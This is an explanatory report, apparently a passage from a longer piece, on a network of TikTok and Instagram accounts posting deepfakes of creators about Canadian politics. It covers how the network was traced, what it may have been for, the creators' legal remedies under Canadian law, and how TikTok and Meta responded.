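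The detector's errors would not be fully independent. A real creator who always uses the same filter might set off the detector every time, so the rule would flag more real accounts than the calculation implies. The rule also needs at least a moderately good detector. With one that catches only 4% of deepfakes, it would find fewer than 1% of the deepfake accounts.

Spreading videos across many accounts gives operators some protection. Each account posted so slowly that even the 60% detector would typically need about a week to flag three of its videos. TikTok could move faster by pooling evidence from accounts that share a device, a script or a typo.

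TikTok's plan became public on 14 July, and the first of the network's videos included in the count appeared on 7 August. All of the network's accounts were still active on 11 November, so TikTok's test had either not started, not covered these accounts or not led to their removal.

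## Where the network was run from and what it may have been for

Steel and colleagues conclude that the network is "almost certainly" run from outside North America because the operators posted videos and registered accounts at times that do not fit North American time zones. Activity also drops off when it is night in East and Southeast Asia. The researchers' only lead on a specific country is that some accounts have Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

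There is strong evidence that the operators were working outside North America, weaker evidence that they were in Asia, and still weaker evidence that they were in China. None of it shows that a government took part. American intelligence agencies use "almost certain" for a probability of 95% to 99%, but academics have no fixed scale, so the phrase is better read here as a firm judgement than as a specific probability.

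### How a quiet spell suggests a time zone

People who post by hand stop when they sleep. Imagine a group of accounts that posts at all hours except between 16:00 and 23:00 UTC, the international reference time. In September, clocks around the world would show these times during the gap:

| Place | Local time during the gap |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | 1 a.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Beijing, Manila | midnight to 7 a.m. |
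| Hanoi, Bangkok | 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Delhi | 9:30 p.m. to 4:30 a.m. |
| London | 5 p.m. to midnight |
| Toronto | noon to 7 p.m. |
| Vancouver | 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. |

The gap in posting matches normal sleeping hours in Beijing. Operators in Toronto would have had to stop at noon every day, start again at 7 p.m. and work until the next morning. A Canadian with a day job might post only outside office hours, but would then also stop at night. Chance does not explain the gap well either, because a network posting evenly around the clock would have published about 930 of its 3,201 videos during any given seven hours of the day.

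Posting times are more useful for ruling places out than for distinguishing between places in nearby time zones. China, the Philippines, Singapore and Western Australia share a time zone, and Vietnam is an hour behind. Even India is hard to exclude in this example, because someone there who went to bed early would leave the same gap in posting. Serapio puts the operators "possibly in east or south Asia", while Steel and colleagues name a slightly different region.

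Someone in London who worked from 9 to 5 would also stop posting at 16:00 UTC, but would not start again until 08:00 UTC, nine hours after the accounts in the example started.

Clock changes could also help show where the operators lived. Most of Europe put its clocks back on 25 October, while China and Southeast Asia do not change theirs. If the operators lived in Europe, their quiet spell should have moved an hour later in UTC after that date. The network posted roughly 1,000 more videos between then and the end of data collection, which should be enough to reveal a shift if the quiet spell starts and ends sharply. Holidays could help distinguish between Asian countries. For instance, offices in mainland China close for National Day in the first week of October, but offices in Vietnam do not.

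### How the times can mislead

Both TikTok and Instagram let users schedule posts, so a video can go up while its maker is asleep. But night in East Asia is daytime in Canada, and a Canadian scheduling videos for Canadian viewers would have little reason to avoid those hours. The operators could have chosen the times to make it look as if they were in Asia, but such care seems unlikely from people who left the same typos on account after account.

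Registration times are useful because few people would bother to schedule the creation of an account, but the operators may have bought accounts that someone else created. Ross and colleagues note that buying an old account and rebranding it can work better than starting a new one, because platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness by its age. A few of the YouTube channels they studied still carried unrelated videos, some of them 18 years old.

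A bought account keeps the time at which the seller registered it, and possibly the seller's country, but the buyer chooses when to post new videos. If a Canadian had bought accounts from a seller in Asia, the registration times would fit Asia, but the videos would go up at times that fit Canada. In this network, neither the registration times nor the posting times fit North America, so purchased accounts alone cannot explain the pattern.

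Hired contractors are harder to account for. If a company in Toronto paid a team in Manila to make the videos, every clue would correctly point to Asia even though the person who ordered the work was in Canada. The researchers' conclusion covers where people ran the accounts, not who paid them.

### What the Chinese settings can show

Instagram labels Raven, the account that used Ashley Hetherington's footage, as based in China. The label identifies a location more specifically than a Chinese-language setting does, since people also read Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and emigrant communities elsewhere, including Canada.

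Mainland China blocks Instagram, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, offers Douyin there instead of TikTok. People in China who want to use the foreign apps usually connect through a server in another country, which can make them appear to be in that country. Chinese exporters and marketing firms routinely do this to reach customers abroad, so an account run from China may have no connection to the government.

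Some operators hide their location more carefully. Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a network from China, disrupted by Meta, whose accounts connected through addresses in Taiwan to seem Taiwanese. If the operators of the Canadian network tried something similar, it failed on at least some accounts. That looks more like indifference than a well-run covert operation, though state operations can be careless too.

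Location clues can also conflict. In *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues studied Facebook pages that advertised deepfaked political content to Canadians during the 2025 election. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, none claimed to be in Canada, and the websites behind the pages were hosted on servers around the world.

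Political falsehoods on TikTok also come from countries other than China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found 91 accounts in several countries, including China, Nigeria and Iran, that pushed them to Americans, according to the AI Incident Database's *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies to Americans* (2024).

### What investigators learned about two earlier networks

The Observatory's two earlier cases from 2026 are a useful guide because investigators later learned more about who was behind each kind of operation.

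When Ross and colleagues reported on the 20 YouTube channels in April, they could not tell who ran them or why. They split 4,474 videos into one-minute segments and had a language model classify each one. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of the segments presented the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40% on genuine separatist channels. About 7% were favourable to joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on the genuine channels.

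Ross and colleagues thought this slant made political influence a plausible aim, and they flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation. They also thought the channels might have covered Alberta as an easy way to get engagement. Ross said profit could not be ruled out, according to The Tyee's *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026).

CBC News then linked three people in the Netherlands to the channels. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that they were connected to an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels. One admitted involvement and the other two denied it.

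Much of the evidence came from a voice actor in Calgary. He had recorded a script about separatism as an audition for what he thought was ordinary freelance work, and the recording ended up on YouTube. When CBC reporters found him, he said "guys from the Netherlands" had hired him and handed over contacts and scripts, one of the reporters told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York.

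Pixel Envy's *The Online Spam Campaign to Support Alberta Separatism* had already reported in April that the X accounts of two of the most-viewed channels carried labels connecting them to the Netherlands. Such labels can be wrong when a connection is routed through another country, but these were accurate. That is a reason to take Instagram's label on Raven seriously, although one correct case is little evidence of how often these labels are wrong.

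The man who admitted involvement denied that there was a coordinated network. He told the Dutch broadcaster BNR that many of the videos were similar because the channels copied one another, according to Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel*. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but a course that teaches everyone the same method could produce similar channels without a common owner. Hired presenters also appeared on only five of the 20 channels, so the three people may not have been behind all of them.

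The Facebook pages exposed in June had a clearer purpose. Lavigne and colleagues found that people mainly in Vietnam ran them to send readers to fake news websites, which earned money from advertising. The pages reused the same story template for politicians from opposing parties, much as the TikTok and Instagram accounts argued both sides of the trade war.

A later CBC and Radio-Canada investigation described a company in Hanoi that publishes AI-generated fake news for profit on a large scale. According to 华侨网's *越南公司大規模發布AI假新聞牟利，加拿大人亦為目標之一* (2026), the company has more than 100 employees, and nearly 200 Facebook pages share articles from about 50 websites linked to it. It is unclear from this account whether these include any of the 340 pages in the June report.

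| | YouTube channels | Facebook pages | TikTok and Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 340 | At least 293 |
| Output | 4,474 videos in about a year | 355,296 posts since 2025 | 3,201 videos in 90 days |
| Political line | Favoured secession | None consistent | None consistent |
| Source of income | Apparently YouTube | Advertising on linked websites | None visible |
| Run from | The Netherlands, at least in part | Mainly Vietnam | Almost certainly outside North America |

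The Vietnamese case weakens the argument that Asian working hours show the Chinese government was involved. The new network was quiet during the night in Southeast Asia, including Vietnam, where businesses already make false political stories for Canadians. The Chinese-language settings are harder to explain if the operators were Vietnamese, unless they bought the accounts or phones from China.

Money seems to have been the motive in both earlier cases, even though the YouTube channels had a strong political slant. But two cases are a small sample, and operators who want money are probably easier to catch. They hire actors, carry advertising and collect payments, which all leave records, while a covert political operation might do none of these things.

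### Paid influence

CityNews Toronto reports that Steel and colleagues suggest three possible purposes for the new network. Someone may be paying the operators to influence Canadians, the operators may be building audiences to use later, or they may be testing a tool or service.

If a client paid for the network, that would explain why the accounts had no visible income, because the payments would happen elsewhere. It would also explain the focus on Canada better than the other two ideas do. The rapid growth fits too, since a client could have paid for more accounts once the first ones did well.

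The network's contradictory messages are the main difficulty in working out its purpose. Most clients want to promote or attack something in particular. In June, OpenAI said that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons criticising Trump's trade and technology policies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). The network's accounts, by contrast, took both sides and did not push any foreign government's narratives.

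A client who only wanted Canadians to quarrel might be happy with posts supporting both sides. Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three groups of accounts linked to Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese operation, that posed as American voters and spread divisive narratives before the 2026 midterms. The report does not connect those accounts to the Canadian network, but they show why the lack of an obvious pro-Beijing message does not rule out China.

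Contractors can also post contradictory videos that their client never wanted. If the client pays per view, the contractor has a reason to post whatever attracts viewers, including a made-up ultimatum that unites Canadians against Trump. This makes paid influence hard to disprove from the videos. A better test would be whether their subjects changed on dates that mattered to a possible client but were not newsworthy, such as the start of a contract or a private negotiation.

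### Building audiences for later use

Operators who wanted to build an audience for later use would post whatever drew followers, then start selling products, promote a cause or sell the accounts themselves. They would not need a consistent message or immediate income. Ross and colleagues saw some YouTube operators delete their videos and switch their channels to other subjects, such as true crime.

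The network may have lacked income simply because it was too young. TikTok's main programme for paying creators has required at least 10,000 followers. The network presumably had fewer than about 61,000 TikTok followers in all, so at most six of its accounts could have been that large. Its Facebook pages had a median of 11,000 followers.

But the operators did not seem to be trying to build up their accounts. They kept adding new ones while almost half went quiet, and the TikTok accounts gained few followers despite their many plays.

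The operators may have been starting many accounts to keep the few that gained large followings. If so, the accounts that stopped posting should mostly be those with few followers, which the researchers could check with the data they already have. If the operators dropped popular and unpopular accounts alike, they were probably not trying to build audiences.

### Testing a tool or service

Someone developing software that turns news into deepfakes would want to try different faces, scripts and formats to see which got through moderation and attracted viewers. The network did much of this. It put six scripts on one clip of Andrei Jikh, used both stolen faces and fully generated avatars, and ran one story on 129 accounts. A tester would not need the narrators to agree with each other or the accounts to make money.

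The network's rapid growth also looks like a trial followed by expansion. A test would not obviously need more than 3,000 videos, though a developer might want to know whether the system still worked at that scale. A company could also show prospective clients the 22.1 million plays as proof of what it could do.

This idea explains the focus on Canada less well, since a developer could also have tested the software on safer subjects. A developer planning to sell political campaigns would have more reason to test political videos, and Canada had a trade war and several votes to cover. Even so, this explanation would not have led anyone to predict the choice of Canada.

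If the network was a test, the same looping method, caption templates or typos should turn up in other countries as the operators find customers. Not finding them would be only weak evidence against the idea, because the operators would have good reason to change their methods after this network was exposed.

The network may also have had no real purpose. Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert, told Serapio that people can make such videos "out of pure boredom". Boredom could explain a few accounts, but this network was posting 108 videos a day by the end. At five minutes of human work per video, that would take nine hours a day, so one bored person could keep it up only if software did nearly all the work.

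The evidence fits a test or an early attempt at a business somewhat better than work for a client with a political aim. Either a test or a business attempt would be consistent with the contradictory messages, the lack of income and the accounts that the operators soon left idle. The case is not strong, mainly because 84% of the videos were about Canada.

### Official statements

The network's operators were still unidentified when Serapio reported on it on 16 November, and no Canadian authority appears to have named a suspect since. Serapio mentions new federal money for a unit of Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, that exposes foreign disinformation campaigns, but does not mention any finding about this network.

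The ministry does name foreign governments when it believes it has the evidence. In March 2025, it announced that it had detected a Spamouflage campaign against Chinese-language commentators in Canada and their families. It raised its concerns with the Chinese embassy and said it would contact social media companies again, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second Spamouflage campaign* (2025).

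In the Spamouflage case, officials could compare new accounts with an operation that researchers had already studied for years. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*, Graphika first reported on Spamouflage in 2019, and Graphika, Mandiant and Microsoft have all linked it to China. Steel and colleagues have not tied the TikTok and Instagram accounts to any known operation, so officials would have much less to start from.

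The government's silence is not evidence for any of the explanations. Officials may be investigating, may have decided the network is ordinary spam, or may have evidence they do not want to publish.

### What evidence would settle attribution

The most useful evidence would be the platforms' records of shared devices, connections and changes of ownership. Ross and colleagues asked YouTube for this kind of information, including the channels' creation and ownership history, and for data on any paid promotion. A shared device would be better evidence than a shared IP address, because operators can route their connections through other countries.

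Payments can help identify the people who run a network. In the case Jao describes, the network paid for $15,000 of advertising on Meta's platforms in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. A network that neither advertises nor earns money leaves no payment records with the platforms. Its operators may still have paid for accounts, voices or lip-sync software, and the sellers may know who they are.

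AI companies may also have records of how the operators made the videos. OpenAI was able to connect the tariff cartoons to Chinese-speaking users because those users had asked ChatGPT for them. If the network's operators used a commercial chatbot or voice service, the provider could search its logs for the ultimatum script. This would not work if the operators ran freely available models on their own computers.

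Operators sometimes reveal information about themselves by mistake. Jao describes an article on a Chinese content farm that was published with part of an AI prompt still in it. The prompt asked for a rewrite in Traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the editing history. A similar mistake in one of the Canadian videos could reveal the operators' language and instructions, though not necessarily their employer.

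The Alberta case depended on a witness. Hetherington and Jikh cannot tell reporters who ran this network, because the operators stole their faces instead of hiring them. Investigators would need to find someone who dealt with the operators, such as an account seller, a scriptwriter or a former employee.

To attribute the network to a government, investigators would also have to show that officials ran the accounts, paid for them or told the operators what to post. Meta made that kind of connection when it tied Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Proof that Raven's operator was in China would not be enough, since a private marketing firm could also be based there.

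## The creators whose faces were used and their legal remedies

A creator whose face the network used has several possible claims under Canadian law. Courts and legislatures mostly shaped those claims around disputes with defendants who could be identified and located, such as advertisers and publishers. The network's operators have no known names or addresses.

### Laine, Butler and Bennett

Steel and colleagues found that some of the creators were Canadian. The Canadians include Jasmin Laine, a conservative political commentator, and Ron Butler, a Toronto mortgage broker who comments on the housing market. Both already talked about subjects in the network's scripts, so a fake Laine discussing Ottawa or a fake Butler discussing house prices would not seem out of character.

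A fake is hardest to notice when it stays close to what the person really thinks. Laine's regular viewers would probably be suspicious if she suddenly praised a Liberal government, but less suspicious if she used a made-up fact to criticise it. Butler's job adds a financial risk, since a client could put off buying a house because of a forecast he never made.

Cole Bennett has attracted hundreds of thousands of followers in two years with commentary on Alberta, Canada and the United States. In October he found deepfakes of himself, and he told Serapio that the makers had put an AI voice over his own video. A voter looking for his opinion on Alberta's referendum could have found one he never expressed.

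Nothing ties those videos to the network. The method sounds similar, but lip-sync software is easy to get, and Bennett did not mention the shared captions or typos that link the 293 accounts.

### What the fakes cost the people in them

Each fake creates a false record of someone's opinions, which can be harmful even if the person agrees with the script. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations in Canada Related to Deepfake Videos and Images* describes a deepfake from February 2025 in which Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities appeared to condemn antisemitism. Johansson objected to it anyway and urged American politicians to pass a law.

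Creators also depend on their followers' trust. Followers who see a fake may think the creator has changed sides or taken money to read propaganda, and those who hear about the fakes may start to doubt the real videos. That doubt is a reasonable worry because people often mistake genuine recordings for synthetic ones.

It is unknown how much trust was lost by the creators whose faces were used. Accounts like Raven did not use the creator's name, so most viewers probably did not know whose face they were seeing. That limits the damage to the creator's reputation but also makes the fakes harder for the creator to find. Researchers could look for lost trust by checking whether the creators' follower counts and comments changed differently after the fakes appeared than those of similar creators.

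Dealing with fakes takes time too. Each creator appeared in at most about 14 videos on average. If saving and reporting each video took 15 minutes, 14 would take three and a half hours. Finding them would probably take longer, since they are scattered across accounts with unfamiliar names and more may appear the next day.

*TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026) describes an American case involving Mohammad Saleem, an immigration lawyer. In August 2024 he began reporting a TikTok account that impersonated his practice, and it was still active in April 2026. At its peak the account had over 90,000 followers, against 160,000 for his real one, and the impostors cheated immigrants out of thousands of dollars in fake legal fees. The fraud made Saleem's case worse than most, but it should also have made it easier to get a platform to act.

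In *The digital safety skill I hope you'll never use*, a guide for Canadians, Weeks advises victims to document a deepfake because the record affects what they can do next. Weeks directs victims of sexual deepfakes to StopNCII.org and people facing fraud to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. Creators whose faces are used to express opinions about tariffs that they don't hold have no equally obvious place to go for help.

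The creators also lose control over their own faces. OpenMedia's *Beyond Copyright* points out that people can change a stolen password but not their face or voice. Forgers also need less material than they used to. The Canadian Bar Association's *We Are Not Ready for Deepfakes* describes anonymous users who planned to make deepfakes of women they knew, in some cases from only a few hundred photographs. Raven's operator needed 21 seconds of one video. Creators can hardly protect themselves by staying offline, because they earn their living on camera.

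### Appropriation of personality

Canada has no federal statute that gives people a general right over their likeness. In the common-law provinces (all except Quebec), the closest claim is the tort of appropriation of personality, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. The plaintiff must show that the defendant used a recognisable likeness without permission for commercial gain.

Ontario's Court of Appeal recognised the tort in *Krouse v. Chrysler Canada Ltd.* (1973). Chrysler's promotional guide for football fans included an action photograph in which the jersey number of Bobby Krouse, a professional football player, was visible. The court accepted that the law could protect a person's marketable image, but Krouse lost because the court held that Chrysler had used the popularity of the game and had not suggested that he endorsed its cars.

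George Athans, a champion water-skier, did better in *Athans v. Canadian Adventure Camps Ltd.* (1977). A summer camp had based a drawing in its brochure on the best-known photograph of him. He won $500, roughly what he could have charged for permission.

The network's videos do not sell anything. The fake Andrei Jikh, for example, talks about the economy without endorsing a product. A creator might still win a claim by showing that a client paid the operators, or that the operators used the videos to advertise their software. But that would require evidence of the network's purpose, which nobody outside it has.

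British Columbia, Manitoba, Saskatchewan, and Newfoundland and Labrador also have privacy statutes that cover likenesses. OpenMedia's description of these as limited to trade and advertising is fair for British Columbia's, but the other three also cover uses for other kinds of gain or advantage. A creator in Saskatchewan might therefore have a better claim than one in British Columbia over the same video. All four statutes allow a plaintiff to sue without proving financial loss, which helps someone whose main complaint is that a stranger is using their face.

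### Defamation and false light

A plaintiff suing for defamation must prove that the defendant published a statement to at least one other person, that it referred to the plaintiff, and that it would tend to lower the plaintiff's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. The court then presumes that the statement is false and harmful unless the defendant proves a defence.

In a defamation claim, publication is easy to show for a public video. Identification can usually be shown too, even if the account uses another name, because people who know the creator will recognise the face. It is harder to show that the video would damage the creator's reputation. A reasonable person would not think less of Jikh for believing that Canada is building a future beyond the United States, which is a respectable opinion.

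Defamation claims over the false stories are stronger. A video in which a commentator reports the invented 48-hour ultimatum as fact suggests that he is careless or dishonest, which is damaging for someone who explains the news for a living. A mortgage broker shown giving reckless advice would have a similar argument. The fakes closest to a creator's real views are the most likely to fool followers, but they may be the hardest to call defamatory.

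Creators could also sue in Ontario for being publicly placed in a false light, a claim a judge recognised in a 2019 family case, *Yenovkian v. Gulian*. The false impression does not have to be defamatory, but a reasonable person must find it highly offensive, and the defendant must have known it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The operators clearly knew, since they made the fakes. It is unclear whether a lip-sync deepfake about tariffs is "highly offensive", though a court might think so if the video attributed invented statements to the creator during a referendum campaign. The defendant in the 2019 case had accused his former wife and her family online of serious crimes, so the ruling offers little guidance on milder falsehoods.

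### Copyright in the original clip

OpenMedia argues that copyright gives deepfake victims little help. Copyright protects creative works, not faces, and the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. A deepfake also may not copy any single image exactly.

The creators whose faces were used may have a claim for copyright infringement. Many film themselves, so they usually own the copyright in the footage, which the operators copied frame after frame. A creator would have to prove ownership and show that the operators copied a substantial part of the work without permission. Evidence such as the pixel comparison of Raven's reel with Ashley Hetherington's TikTok could prove copying.

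Canadian copyright law also gives authors moral rights. An author can object if someone damages the author's honour or reputation by altering a work or using it in association with a cause. These rights are unusually well suited to a case where a video about dating was stolen and turned into one about Alberta's referendum.

The main practical advantage of copyright is that a complaint can get a video removed without a lawsuit. Canadian law only requires the host to pass the complaint on to whoever posted the video. American law protects platforms from liability if they remove the material promptly, and large platforms have built their complaint systems around that law. A poster who formally disputes the removal must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of an American court. Operators who want to stay anonymous are unlikely to give their real details.

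A takedown affects only the copies the creator has found, and the operators can post another within minutes. It also does not help someone whose face came from footage owned by a broadcaster or another creator. Copyright is still probably the most useful of these claims for a creator who filmed the original.

### Privacy law and Quebec's image right

Privacy law fits political deepfakes badly because the operators added something false to a public video and did not reveal anything private. The federal privacy statute, PIPEDA, restricts what businesses do with personal information, which can include a person's image, but only in the course of commercial activity. A creator would again have to show that the network was a business.

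The statute can apply to foreigners. In 2017, the Federal Court ruled against Globe24h, a Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions, made them searchable by people's names and charged for quick removal. The court ordered its operator to take the decisions down and pay the complainant $5,000. But Canadian officials knew who he was, and Romania's own regulator had also acted against him.

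Quebec law fits the creators' situation better. The Civil Code lists using a person's "name, image, likeness or voice" as a possible invasion of privacy unless the purpose is to legitimately inform the public. The plaintiff must show a fault, an injury and a link between the two, but not commercial gain.

The leading case on Quebec's right to one's image is *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998). A magazine published a photograph of a 17-year-old, Pascale Aubry, sitting on the steps of a building in Montreal. She had not agreed to its publication, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an award of $2,000 even though the picture was not insulting and she was in a public place. If an ordinary photograph can violate this right, a video altered by software to change what a person says should be an easier case, because invented speech can hardly count as legitimate information.

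Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms also allows punitive damages for an unlawful and intentional violation. The claim needs a real connection to Quebec, such as an injury suffered there, so a creator from Calgary could not choose Quebec law just because it is more generous.

### Suing someone you cannot find

All of these lawsuits need a defendant. An applicant can ask a Canadian court for a Norwich order, named after an English case from the 1970s, which makes a third party disclose information that would identify a wrongdoer. The applicant must show a genuine claim and that the third party is the only practical source of the information. Such an order could require TikTok or Instagram to hand over an email address, phone number or connection record.

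That might identify a careless operator, or it might lead to a rented server or the person who sold the account. If the creator learns only that the operator is somewhere in East Asia, a judge may let them deliver the court papers by direct message and may rule in their favour if nobody responds, but the judgment would be against someone whose name and country are unknown.

The cost makes a Norwich order unattractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that obtaining and following up an order costs $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of identifying the operator. If the creator then won $5,000, the maximum statutory damages in Canada for non-commercial copyright infringement, the expected return would be $500, before the cost of a trial or of collecting the money. If all 226 people whose likenesses the network reportedly used shared the initial cost, each would pay about $88, but they would be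 no more likely to find an operator who could pay.

A witness quoted by openparliament.ca told MPs that seeking a remedy is "laborious, slow and expensive" and that governments should not leave it entirely to victims.

Platforms and software companies are easier to find than the operators. In the United States, the voice actor Paul Lehrman sued Lovo, accusing the company of selling a clone of his voice. A New York judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025. OpenMedia reports that someone had used a clone of his voice in a YouTube video spreading misinformation about a war. The creators in the Canadian case do not know which programs the operators used, and the maker of a general-purpose lip-sync tool could say it had never heard of the creators.

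Platforms are also difficult to sue. A Government of Canada report on deepfakes says that social media companies currently carry little liability for circulating them. The USMCA, the trade agreement at the centre of the dispute with Washington, may help keep that liability low. It generally bars its members from holding a platform liable as if it had written its users' posts, but it makes an exception for intellectual property. OpenMedia wants Canada to amend the Copyright Act to protect faces and voices, as a Danish proposal would. The amendment might bring likenesses under the exception, although the United States could dispute whether a face is intellectual property.

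The Danish model would also require the person distributing a deepfake to prove that the subject had consented. This would add little against operators who never appear in court. It would be more useful in a complaint to a platform, because creators would not have to prove that they had not consented.

Courts can sometimes order a platform to help even if it has done nothing wrong. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the company Equustek was suing had left British Columbia and kept selling the disputed products online from an unknown location. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove that company's websites from search results worldwide, though an American court later blocked enforcement in the United States. A creator could ask for a similar order against TikTok, but Equustek at least knew whom it was suing, and it still took years of litigation to get the order.

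British Columbia has a faster process for intimate images, including ones altered with AI. A tribunal can order a platform to remove an image without first identifying who posted it. A similar process for other stolen likenesses would remove the creators' biggest obstacle, though a tribunal would find it harder to decide which political videos to remove than which intimate images.

### The two federal measures

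Serapio lists the Strong and Free Elections Act among the steps Ottawa has taken against deepfakes and disinformation. The Act received royal assent in June 2026, about two months before the earliest of the network's videos that the researchers counted. But federal election law is poorly suited to dealing with these videos. Provinces make the rules for their own elections and referendums, so federal law would not normally govern campaign material about the votes in Quebec, Alberta or British Columbia. The midterms came under American law.

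Election law also tends to protect candidates and the voting process. The Canada Elections Act, for example, already made it an offence to impersonate a candidate, a party's representative or an election official with intent to mislead. Hetherington, Jikh and the Canadian creators were none of these. The offence would fit a deepfake of a party leader during the next federal campaign much better.

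The proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, comes closer because its labelling requirement would cover lip-sync deepfakes even outside election periods. In early December, the bill was still in committee and would also have to pass the Senate.

Labels would help viewers more than creators. A labelled video still uses the creator's face, and experiments suggest that some people would still rely on its claims. A legal duty would not enable TikTok to recognise these fakes, though the threat of penalties would give it a reason to spend more on detection. Any duties that depend on the bill's list of harmful content would presumably not apply to a video like Raven's, since the list does not include false political claims.

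Parliament has moved further on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. McGill University's *Rise of AI deepfakes fuels urgent call for stronger protections* (2026) reports that Canada was moving to criminalize non-consensual sexual deepfakes after court rulings exposed gaps that had let offenders avoid conviction. Sexual deepfakes usually harm their victims much more severely than the tariff videos do, and nobody needs to see them to take part in a political debate. These are good reasons to treat them differently, but creators whose faces are used in political deepfakes are left with mostly older laws.

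### The free-expression objections

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression even when it is false. In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down the crime of spreading false news, which had been used to prosecute a Holocaust denier. In 2021, an Ontario judge struck down a federal ban on certain false statements about election candidates because it could punish people who believed what they were saying. Parliament then limited the offence to people who knew the statement was false.

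A ban on false political videos would face the same problem. Someone would have to decide which claims about tariffs were false, and the two governments disagree on that. A rule about likenesses avoids this question, because a court could find that Jikh never said Canada's economy is collapsing without deciding whether it is.

A general ban on unauthorised likenesses could remove a lot of legitimate expression. Satirists rarely have their targets' consent, and the Ontario Bar Association's *Unmasking Deception* includes satire among the legitimate uses of deepfakes. Livernoche and colleagues also found that most of the suspected fakes in the 2025 election were harmless or not political.

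OpenMedia proposes exceptions for parody, satire and social commentary, unless the content is defamatory or deliberate disinformation. Excluding disinformation again raises the problem of deciding what is true. A narrower rule would cover only realistic videos that falsely show a real person speaking, if they lack both that person's consent and a clear notice. It would cover Raven's reel but not an obvious cartoon of Carney. Satirists could still publish realistic fakes without consent if they added a notice, though the notice might spoil the joke.

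Another objection is that platforms facing penalties would remove anything that drew a complaint, including real footage that a politician claimed was fake. Copyright complaints are already open to this kind of abuse. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking complainants for the original clip where one exists, giving posters a quick appeal and penalising false complaints. Creators such as Hetherington could easily supply the original. Cases where the complainant can't supply one, such as a politician secretly filmed at a dinner, would need a slower review because the footage might be real.

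Mohit Rajhans, the media and technology expert who spoke to Serapio, wants governments and platforms to share more information, and suggested using "surveillance technology" to find people who could be held accountable. That technology could also expose anonymous critics, such as the Chinese-language commentators in Canada whom Spamouflage targeted. A Norwich order is slower but safer, because a judge looks at one request at a time and weighs the anonymous person's privacy against the claim.

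TikTok could remove the accounts without a new law because the Charter limits governments, not private companies. CTV News reported that TikTok removed them in November. The company also needed no new law to offer its tool for finding AI-made copies of a person's face, but CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) describes the tool as open to politicians and accounts with many followers. A smaller creator would still have to find the fakes some other way.

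## How TikTok and Meta responded

All 293 accounts were online on 11 November. Steel and colleagues published their findings the next day, and by late morning on the 13th TikTok had said it had removed accounts associated with the network. CTV News carried TikTok's statement less than a day after CityNews Toronto first covered the research.

The network had been posting for 14 weeks by then. At its final pace of about 100 videos a day, it would have added roughly 900 after the researchers stopped counting on 4 November. If those videos had eventually matched the network's average number of plays, each extra day of posting would have brought nearly 700,000 plays.

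The timing suggests that TikTok was slow to find the accounts but removed them quickly once it had. The removal may have taken more than a day, since TikTok could already have been investigating, or the researchers could have sent it their list before publishing. Still, TikTok had the accounts' registration and login records all along, and the researchers found the network without them.

Serapio cites technology experts who warn that social media companies can't police the volume of content their own apps help to generate. One of them, Mohit Rajhans, also blames the business model, because companies that earn money from AI tools are reluctant to restrict them. TikTok had little financial reason to keep the network, whose plays were a tiny part of its traffic, but the business model is a more convincing explanation of what companies spend on moderation. TikTok said in 2025 that better technology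 would let it cut moderation jobs, according to a story by the news agency AFP on CP24's website, but its automatic labels missed nearly all of the network's stolen-face videos.

### What the companies have disclosed

CTV News mentions deepfake videos in its headline but accounts in its summary. The difference matters because an account can keep posting after a video is removed, unless the platform removes the account and all its videos with it.

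It is unclear how many of the 257 TikTok accounts the company removed, which rule it applied and whether any of them returned. TikTok could have treated them as spam, impersonation, misleading AI content or a covert influence operation. It has regularly published reports on the influence operations it disrupts, with the number of accounts in each, so classifying the accounts as an influence operation would probably leave a public record. TikTok usually counts spam accounts only in a total, such as the 86 million fake accounts it removed in the first quarter of 2026.

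TikTok sometimes gives figures for a particular country. The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026) reports that, ahead of Israel's October vote, the company removed more than 45,000 videos between June and September for breaking its election rules, along with 1,431 accounts that impersonated Israeli candidates and officials. Nobody outside TikTok knows how many videos it missed or how often the removed ones had been watched. In the Canadian case, a figure from TikTok would be much more informative, because anyone could compare it with the 257 on the researchers' list.

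Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it removed the 36 Instagram accounts, which had drawn about 4 million plays.

Meta's rules ban coordinated inauthentic behaviour whatever the posts say, so the company would not have needed to prove that the videos were false or AI-generated. A Meta representative told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the company had used this policy to remove thousands of accounts and pages belonging to Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese operation. Removing 36 accounts would be a much smaller task. Instagram's December labelling rule limits how widely the app recommends unlabelled AI videos but leaves the accounts in place, so it is no substitute for that policy.

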